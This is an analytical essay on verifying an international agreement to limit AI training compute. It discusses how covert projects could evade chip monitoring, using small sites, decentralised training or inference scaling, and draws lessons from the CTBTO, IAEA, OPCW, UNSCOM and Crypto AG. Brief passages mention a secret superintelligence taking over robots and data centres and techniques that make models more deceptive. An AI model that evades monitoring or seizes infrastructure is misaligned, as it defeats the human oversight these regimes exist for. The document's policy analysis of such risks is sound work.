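A verifier that watches only big sites also gives cheats a reason to use small ones. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work on verification makes this point and recommends tracking chips instead of buildings. Suppose the verifier ignores any site with fewer than 10,000 H100s, and a developer has 12 sites with 9,000 each. Together, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 26 hours without inspection. Even if spreading the work halved their efficiency, it would take a little over two days.

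So far, training across distant sites has worked only on a small scale. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the largest successful decentralised run reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models and used specialised AI chips. This thousandfold gap is reassuring for now. But it is so large because chips need to communicate frequently, and that need is weakening, as the run that synchronised only every 38 minutes showed.

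Personal machines are a much more distant problem. The planners estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. As Alexander says, even the Chinese government couldn't recruit that many in secret. But after three years of threefold annual improvement, training a model as good as today's best would take only 0.2 to 0.4 per cent.

### Capability without training

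A limit on training doesn't cover what people can do by running a finished model for longer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on one attempt in 20, and its user can recognise a correct answer. Making 100 attempts raises the chance of success from 5 per cent to over 99 per cent. The 100 attempts use a hundred times as much compute as one, but none of it is training, so a verifier that adds up training operations would not record it.

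Hidden chips could therefore be dangerous even if nobody trained a model on them. A project with a strong finished model could run many copies of it to do research, including on better algorithms. A verifier could try to limit inference too, but then it would have to watch chips that serve ordinary customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to tasks such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements, which a verifier would have to distinguish from a hidden research effort.

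Special chips might make monitoring easier. MIRI suggests hardware designed to be useless for training, which customers could use with little supervision. Today's inference chips would probably be inefficient at training, but a determined state might still train models on them. And even a chip that could only run models would not limit how long they ran.

### Keeping a hidden project behind

The planners think a verifier can miss some chips, because a covert project is tolerable as long as it stays well behind the declared ones. One of the planners gave the example of a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million, of which about half go to AI research and development. The declared developers would together have 200 times as much compute for research as the hidden project. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculates that a country hiding 1.5 per cent of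 the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

This is the best argument for a verifier that watches only large sites, because the verifier then only has to keep hidden projects far behind declared ones instead of finding everything, which is impossible. But a hidden project could catch up if its algorithms improved while the declared projects stood still. A 200-fold disadvantage would disappear in less than five years if algorithms improved threefold each year, in three years at sixfold, and in about nine at 1.8-fold. These figures assume, pessimistically, that the hidden project gets every improvement. The planners' decade therefore seems to depend less on the number of chips than on how well governments can slow the spread of algorithms.

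Plan A lets capabilities grow mainly through more chips, because a covert project can copy a better algorithm but not a data centre. Davidson's Forethought essay lists some ways to keep covert projects behind if governments let software improve instead. Companies could protect their research better, favour algorithms that work only at a large scale, and design chips and software to fit each other so closely that the software would run badly on anyone else's hardware.

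A commenter who favours a stricter plan believes most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so a hidden project that couldn't buy replacements would shrink over time. The planners expect that better technology, including lie detectors of a kind that doesn't exist yet, would eventually let governments rule out covert projects almost completely.

The argument is much weaker for a complete halt. If the declared projects stop, a hidden one can overtake them even if it progresses slowly. In the discussion of Plan A's announcement, Kokotajlo said that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A but might give it a real one under a long pause. He suggested that by 2040 such a project might have improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and be only a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else was still negotiating how to restart.

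The commenter had proposed that governments destroy many of the chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. Rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years, so if the agreement broke down, the race that followed would be much slower. A secret superintelligence would also find few robots and data centres to take over, and would have to build its own where others could see. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. The proposal would require less monitoring than either of the other approaches, because there would be little left to monitor, but it would harm almost everyone who uses computers.

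### Watching smaller machines

The most direct response to better algorithms is to lower the threshold for monitoring. If 300,000 untracked chips were in groups of 16, there would be nearly 19,000 groups to find. The threshold would also have to keep falling as algorithms improved. With a threefold improvement each year, a threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to less than one H100 after three years. With a sixfold improvement, it would have to fall to about a thirteenth of an H100, which is roughly the power of an expensive graphics card for video games.

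Each cut to the monitoring threshold brings in people with less connection to superintelligence, first universities and small companies, then people who play games or edit films at home. If the verifier also had to know what they were computing, the system would come close to the universal monitoring that Bostrom described. MIRI says most ordinary processors and graphics cards are currently too weak to need monitoring, but that states will eventually have to change what counts as AI compute.

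Plan A would limit consumer hardware rather than monitor its owners. If the total computing power of the world's consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, governments would put a tradable cap on the hardware, have manufacturers redesign it so that it couldn't train AI, or both. Alexander says this would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and sooner if AI caused an economic boom. Buyers might have to pay a tax, but nobody would need a licence for a laptop. This is far less intrusive than inspecting homes. But the trigger is based only on the amount of hardware, and a threefold improvement in algorithms has the same effect as a threefold increase in hardware. If such improvements reached the public, the cap would have to come much earlier.

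### Closing off finished models

Restrictions on open-weight models would make it harder for a hidden project to avoid limits on training by downloading a strong model instead. Plan A would ban new open-weight models from about 2030. The ban would need little monitoring, because few companies can afford to train leading models and nobody would search computers for old ones.

Alexander suggests that the ban on open-weight models may be a smaller loss than it seems. Recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, and he doubts that companies would spend $10 billion on a model in 2030 and then give it away. Governments might ban them anyway, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards against misuse. He still considers the ban a real loss of freedom, and critics of Plan A also object to the loss of privacy.

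The ban would also leave existing models in circulation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought Plan A relied on an unsafe assumption about these models. The plan would require companies to publish new research, and someone might use a published technique to make an old open-weight model dangerous. This is a particular problem for a plan that tries to spread knowledge widely while controlling capability.

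### Restricting research

MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research. Scher and colleagues say the prohibitions would be narrow, covering work that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The second category might include research on training across many small sites. To check such a ban, a verifier has to find out what people are thinking about and telling one another, which can't be learned by counting chips.

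A supporter of limits on publishing AI research pointed out that the United States has long restricted what experts may publish about radar and nuclear weapons. The supporter argued that AI has advanced largely because researchers shared their ideas, as Google did when it published the design behind today's language models, and that stopping this exchange would slow progress more than anything else. Kokotajlo replied that, besides raising the usual concerns about free speech, this would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and the companies' safety claims. He was open to it if governments had the will and someone could reduce the harm.

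Another commenter used a story to illustrate a further, practical difficulty. An Indian company publishes a harmless-looking paper about making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, but tests don't show it. By the time American officials raise the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the technique. A month later there are signs that it may make models more deceptive, and the American president would have to threaten other leaders over a score that few people understand. The commenter doubted that governments could slow progress by more than a factor of two in this way, and trusted them far more to control factories and chips.

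The story is invented, but it describes a real weakness of Plan A, which also relies on regulators to forbid dangerous techniques. According to another commenter, one of the plan's authors said on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, because the duty to publish would not discourage research enough. A twofold slowdown would still be useful. If compute requirements halved every 16 months instead of every eight, a fixed limit would be about five times too high after three years instead of 23 times.

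### People who might talk

People who work on a secret project can reveal it even when sensors miss it. MIRI recommends whistleblower programmes, which have exposed misconduct in other sensitive industries, and prearranged interviews with insiders. Spies might also uncover a covert project. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry guessed that the chance of this was over 70 per cent, assuming the great powers had already shown how seriously they took the danger.

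How much these methods find depends heavily on the size of the project. Suppose that each person who knows the secret has a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reveals it within a year is then about 92 per cent for a project of 500 people and about 22 per cent for one of 50. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and a state can punish families or recruit only loyal people, so the chances could be much lower. AI that can do the work of researchers would also reduce the number of people who need to know.

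These methods intrude on only a small group of people, but the intrusion is personal. Foreign officials would question researchers about their work, and governments might watch their travel and contacts. Speaking honestly could be dangerous for a person under an authoritarian government. Unlike a limit on FLOP, these methods are not made obsolete directly by better algorithms, so they become a larger part of any agreement that lasts.

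### Treating the checks as temporary

Governments that won't accept ever closer monitoring can plan for the agreement to end, as Plan A does. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that rivals who don't trust each other can no longer make a deal once a dangerous AI needs only the sort of hardware a university department owns, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. He thinks that modest measures could delay that point, but that preventing it might take authoritarian methods or a general economic slowdown. He would rather get what the world needs from the agreement within a decade or two.

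He also doubts, for political reasons, that an agreement would survive much longer. The main American-Russian treaties on strategic nuclear weapons lasted decades, but the last of them was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

The purpose of the pause in Plan A is to use AI systems about as capable as the best human experts to work out how to make more powerful ones safe, by around 2040 in the story. MIRI's draft sets no such date. Scher and colleagues admit that advances in AI could make their agreement less effective, and warn that the longer governments wait to sign one, the more likely such advances are to make strong verification impossible.

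A temporary regime intrudes less because governments never have to extend it to small machines. But nobody can predict well how soon better algorithms will make it ineffective, or how long the necessary safety research will take. If the research took 20 years and counting chips was useful for only seven, governments would again have to choose between watching many more people and giving up the limit. They would also have to decide what to do with the monitoring equipment already installed.

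## Have international monitoring bodies stayed within their limits?

Governments have installed monitoring equipment on other states' territory before, and there is a record of how they used it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) listens for nuclear explosions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapons stores. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. Crypto AG was a private Swiss maker of cipher machines, but its history is relevant to any verifier that has to buy its equipment.

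| | What it collected | Who could read it | Who judged | What happened under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO | Seismic, sound and radioactivity readings | Every state that has signed the treaty | Each state for itself | The sensors kept running, but nobody could settle a disputed event |
| IAEA | Accounts of nuclear material, samples, camera footage | IAEA staff, in confidence | IAEA experts, then a board of 35 states | Members widened its access after Iraq; Iran later cut it off |
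| OPCW | Declarations, samples, documents | OPCW staff, who report to member states | OPCW experts, then member states | No state used its strongest right |
| UNSCOM | Video, documents, interviews, aerial photographs | Its staff, many on loan from governments | Its chairman, then the Security Council | The United States spied through it, and inspections stopped for four years |
| Crypto AG | Nothing, as far as its customers knew | The customers and, secretly, two intelligence agencies | Nobody | Customers kept buying for decades |

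### Sensors that every state can read

The CTBTO comes closest to a verifier that can only report. The CTBTO (2026) said in February that 307 of its 337 planned facilities were working. They detect shock waves in the ground and the oceans, sounds too low for people to hear, and radioactive material in the air. The readings go to Vienna, where software and analysts look for signs of an explosion. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November that AI already helps analysts find faint signals, and that all 188 states that have signed the treaty can see the data.

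This openness is possible because the readings contain few secrets. Scientists also use them to warn of tsunamis and to study whales, and nobody seems to object. Records of a laboratory's computing would be much more sensitive. The treaty text published by the CTBTO does protect some material: a state that receives information in confidence must keep it confidential and use it only for the treaty's purposes.

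The organisation describes an event and leaves each state to decide what caused it. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official put the event's magnitude at about 2.75. Floyd confirmed that the sensors had picked up two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but both were far below 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly the smallest explosion the network can identify. He said the data could not show what had caused them. China denied the accusation, and *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that independent experts also had doubts.

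The treaty has other ways to resolve such a dispute, including consultations and on-site inspections, but states can't use them until it takes effect. That requires ratification by 44 named countries, and according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), nine have yet to ratify. Both the accuser and the accused are among them. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, adds that the time since 2020 would make an investigation harder anyway.

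Inspectors might struggle even if the treaty were in force. An inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 states on the organisation's council, and its area can't be more than 50 kilometres across. The CTBTO places the two events about 59 kilometres apart, so a single inspection could not cover both. In 1963, negotiators could not agree on how many inspections a year should follow doubtful signals. No inspection can take place under the test-ban treaty until it enters into force, but in November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were in Namibia to rehearse one.

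The designers aimed to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes, and with better sensors the network now detects explosions half that size. Floyd says it will become more sensitive but will never register explosions close to zero, which the treaty also bans. An AI verifier would similarly miss any computing below the smallest amount its instruments could detect.

The CTBTO's monitoring network has survived political quarrels fairly well. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, but the last of Russia's 32 facilities was certified that December, and Floyd says they all still send data. China's record is less clear. PISM cites a 2020 US government report that said China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. The report referred readers to classified intelligence for the details, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. Whether or not the claim is true, any state that hosts a sensor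 can cut it off.

### How the IAEA's access grew

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in practice checked only that states had not diverted the nuclear material they had declared, mostly at declared sites. In Iraq, they regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared uranium accounted for, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had ordered it to let them search.

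The agency's members then agreed to give it more access. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. It binds only the states that accept it, and more than 140 have. They have to tell the IAEA about many activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines. They also have to let inspectors visit places other than their declared nuclear facilities at short notice and take dust samples there.

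Supporters of a narrow verifier can point out that governments voted for the IAEA's wider powers of access and each decided separately whether to accept them, so the agency did not take them for itself. Critics can respond that the narrow mandate did not survive its first serious failure. An AI verifier that checked only declared data centres, and correctly reported no violations there while a covert project went ahead elsewhere, would probably face the same demand for wider access.

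States can also withdraw their consent. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol provisionally until 2006, did so again under its 2015 nuclear deal with world powers, and stopped in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the agency's board, says that without the protocol, inspectors can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material.

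### Spying through the inspectors

UNSCOM had far stronger rights than the IAEA, because the Security Council had imposed it on a defeated country. But it depended on governments, especially the United States, for experts, equipment and intelligence. Its inspectors also needed to know how Iraq was hiding weapons, so they listened in on Iraqi communications with help from several governments. This made it difficult to distinguish inspection from espionage.

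American newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM's inspections to spy on Iraq. In March the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the radio system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to Baghdad. They reportedly used it for about three years to intercept Iraqi military communications, without UNSCOM's knowledge. The Post relied largely on unnamed officials, but UNSCOM's first chairman, Rolf Ekéus, said publicly in 2002 that the United States and other countries had pressed inspectors for information outside their mandate, including where Saddam Hussein was.

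The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq admitted no replacements until November 2002. Iraq had been obstructing inspectors for years, so the disclosures were not the only reason it kept them out, but they made its accusations of spying much harder to dismiss. UNSCOM's successor hired its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments.

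The hidden equipment apparently intercepted messages that had nothing to do with the cameras. An inspector who compared the pictures sent with the pictures received would have found nothing wrong. Monitoring of AI could have the same problem. In Cankaya's design, the prover's recalculation should expose extra data on a network tap's cable, but not a radio receiver inside the tap's casing. To find a receiver, someone would have to take apart taps that the country being checked was free to choose.

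In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported, drawing partly on an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG in 1970. They had its engineers weaken the encryption machines it sold so that American and German codebreakers could read customers' messages. More than 120 countries were customers over the years. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

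Some customers were suspicious, and Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, but many governments went on buying. The Soviet Union and China were never customers, so most of the victims were countries without the expertise to make their own machines or to find the flaw in someone else's. A US-China agreement on AI could put other countries in the same position, because they would have to rely on instruments built by one or both of those powers.

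Switzerland's reputation for neutrality helped Crypto AG sell its machines, so a supplier's nationality is weak protection. Requiring computers from several suppliers to agree, as in Cankaya's isolated room, is stronger. Even if the CIA secretly owned one supplier and falsified its computers' results, the Chinese computers would still give a different answer. This protects China because it can make its own computers, but Malaysia or Brazil would have to choose whose computers to trust.

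### Iran and the sealed recordings

The 2015 deal with Iran gave the IAEA automated equipment like that proposed for monitoring AI. At the Natanz enrichment plant, a device continuously measured how enriched the uranium was. Cameras watched workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later, and in February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether.

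IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) describes the compromise the two sides then reached. The equipment would keep recording, and inspectors would service it every three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency could open them and fill in the missing period. AI verification designs that leave the records with the prover depend on a similar idea.

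The sealed recordings lasted about 16 months. In June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. The agency installed new cameras there that December, but could not be certain that nobody had made parts in the meantime. In June 2022 Iran told the agency to remove cameras and other devices that went beyond Iran's basic safeguards agreement, though more than 40 other cameras stayed. Iran had been withholding the footage to press the other parties to restore the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

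The IAEA thought it might still reconstruct the record if the equipment went back within three to four weeks, but it did not go back. By September 2025, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency had permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

War then closed most of the remaining sites. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Israel must have planned the attack well before the board voted, so the finding probably didn't cause it. But the timing gave Iran a reason to treat inspectors' reports as a step towards war. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in September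 on how to resume inspections. On 20 November the board asked the agency for detailed reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the September agreement the same day. American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026.

By June 2026, inspectors could visit only one of Iran's declared nuclear sites, the Bushehr power station. They had estimated that before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, fairly close to the level used in weapons, but they no longer knew how much it had or where it was. They also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had announced on 12 June 2025. Commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan that had held some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

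The dispute was still open in late November. The board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). At a Security Council meeting in October, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, urged Iran to grant immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026), and in his report of 13 November he suggested that Iran could let inspectors back gradually. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi said that Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

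Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Press TV, which is Iranian state television. He was right that the attacks drove the inspectors out, and the United States, one of the four governments demanding their return, had taken part in the attacks. But the IAEA says that 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped the attacks of June 2025. Three of the 13 are built or planned reactor units at Bushehr, and the agency's June 2026 report says that inspectors had no access to the other ten during the period it covered. Iran says that the continuing threat of attack makes normal inspection impossible.

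The IAEA kept to its mandate throughout, and the mandate did not allow it to force its way back in. After the cameras in Iran went off, the agency turned to commercial satellite images, and governments presumably relied more on their own spies. When a state refuses agreed monitoring, the monitoring that replaces it has no agreed limits on the information it collects.

A gap in the monitoring record would be more dangerous for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA thought it could bridge a gap of three weeks, but in that time 10,000 H100s could in theory perform nearly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 18 times the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty. Inspectors who return to Iran can look for the uranium and weigh it. A model trained during a gap would fit on a few disks, and wiping the chips afterwards would not delete copies stored elsewhere. An AI agreement would therefore have to set in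 advance how many days of missing data count as a breach.

### A right that no state has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has one of the strongest inspection rights in any treaty. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in that country at short notice. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs a majority in favour.

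No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accuser would have to make the charge openly, might find nothing, and could expect a challenge in return. Syria would have been an obvious case. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme, which governments thought the OPCW had verifiably eliminated by 2016. SIPRI says investigators later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Other states had good reason to suspect this, but Russia was protecting the Syrian government, and those states used other procedures instead.

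Access improved after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. According to the OPCW (2026), its staff visited 20 places in Syria between March 2025 and April 2026, took 19 samples and collected about 6,000 documents. The new authorities cooperated and handed over more than 50,000 further pages. At least two of the places may contain things that Syria should have declared. Inspectors had not found this material in the previous decade, despite having a formal right to go anywhere.

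The OPCW has been more successful with routine work that involves no accusations. By 2023 it had overseen the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that its members had declared. AI verification could follow a similar pattern. Regular visits to declared data centres would probably happen, but a right to search a suspected military site might go unused for as long as both sides feared what a search would find.

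### Why AI would need a new kind of inspectorate

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a way round this reluctance. They start from an Uppsala University database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties among many states, an organisation supplied the inspectors 47 per cent of the time. These organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

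From this, the three conclude that an AI treaty among many states should have its own inspectorate, which would rely first on continuous monitoring and use visits as a backup. The figures support this less than they appear to, because they count what governments wrote into treaties, not which arrangements caught cheats. They also suggest that a first agreement between only the United States and China would have no inspectorate. Both countries would probably insist on monitoring each other directly, for example with satellites. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with such national surveillance come from treaties between two states, but the Uppsala group would like an AI treaty among many states to include one.

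The proposed monitoring network would combine data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use with information volunteered by companies. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites. Unusual computing activity would also trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, 1,000 sites would produce about 37 unnecessary visits a year. This seems manageable, since the IAEA carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year.

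If inspections were automatic, no one would have to make an accusation to start one, but the host government could still refuse it. Governments would still argue about what counts as unusual activity, but they would do so earlier, when negotiating the rules. Patterns in the use of cloud services are information about customers, so monitoring them would raise the same privacy objections as Plan A. Grid and export data would reveal less about individuals.

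Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes a more practical approach, comparing 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states with possible equivalents for AI. The paper takes no position on whether an "IAEA for AI" is a good idea. It discusses three tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
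| Database of public information | Public record of model releases, patents, chip shipments and social media posts | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Companies publish more about computing, incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of chips and other hardware at a data centre | Low |

The ratings are almost the opposite of what a narrow verifier would need. A list of chips is the most precise evidence of the three and reveals little about anyone's users, but the monitoring body needs the power to demand it. Building the database requires nobody's permission, so it has no agreed limits. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, photographs and social media posts, and is updated twice a day. AI software ranks each item by relevance, and analysts check the results by hand. A similar database for monitoring AI development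 that followed researchers' posts and job changes could become quite intrusive without breaking any treaty.

Krawec's most useful point for an AI verifier is that the IAEA compares what states report with what inspectors find and what others publish, so one source can expose a gap or an error in another. A verifier with several coarse sources might therefore not need a very intrusive one. Before 1991, however, the agency mostly compared a state's declarations with the material that state had declared, so this method did not help in Iraq.

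The Uppsala group identifies three differences between AI and older fields, one of which is civilian use. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian purpose, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge how dangerous a capability is. This slightly overstates the contrast, because Syria's forces also used chlorine, which water companies buy in bulk, and the chemical weapons treaty bans such substances only when someone intends them as weapons. But the OPCW has never had to apply that test to equipment used across most of the economy.

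Another difference is that an AI monitoring body would have to inspect private companies, although the OPCW already inspects commercial chemical plants, which is why the Uppsala group would model an AI body on it. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Matching those salaries for 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, which is affordable compared with what the companies spend on computing. Loyalty is a harder problem, because inspectors who came from the companies and expected to return would be inspecting their past and future employers. UNSCOM had a similar weakness with staff on loan from governments.

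The OPCW's experience suggests that simply limiting how long inspectors serve is a poor remedy. Its inspectors can stay for only seven years, and the Uppsala group says the organisation is already losing expertise as a result. Members can also gain influence through funding. The IAEA's work on the Iran deal and the Additional Protocol in Iran cost an estimated €10.4 million a year in 2025, and voluntary contributions covered 44 per cent. An AI verifier that relied on donations for its most sensitive inspections would be easier for rich members to steer.

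The last difference is that AI changes quickly. The inspection rules for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, but the Uppsala group puts the cycle of change in AI at six to 24 months. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's members took six years, or three to 12 AI cycles, to approve the Additional Protocol, and individual states took longer to accept it. An AI verifier would need authority to update its technical methods without a new treaty each time, but the more freely it could do so, the less its original limits would restrict it. Governments could let its experts change how they measure computing, but keep the decision to collect new kinds of data for themselves.
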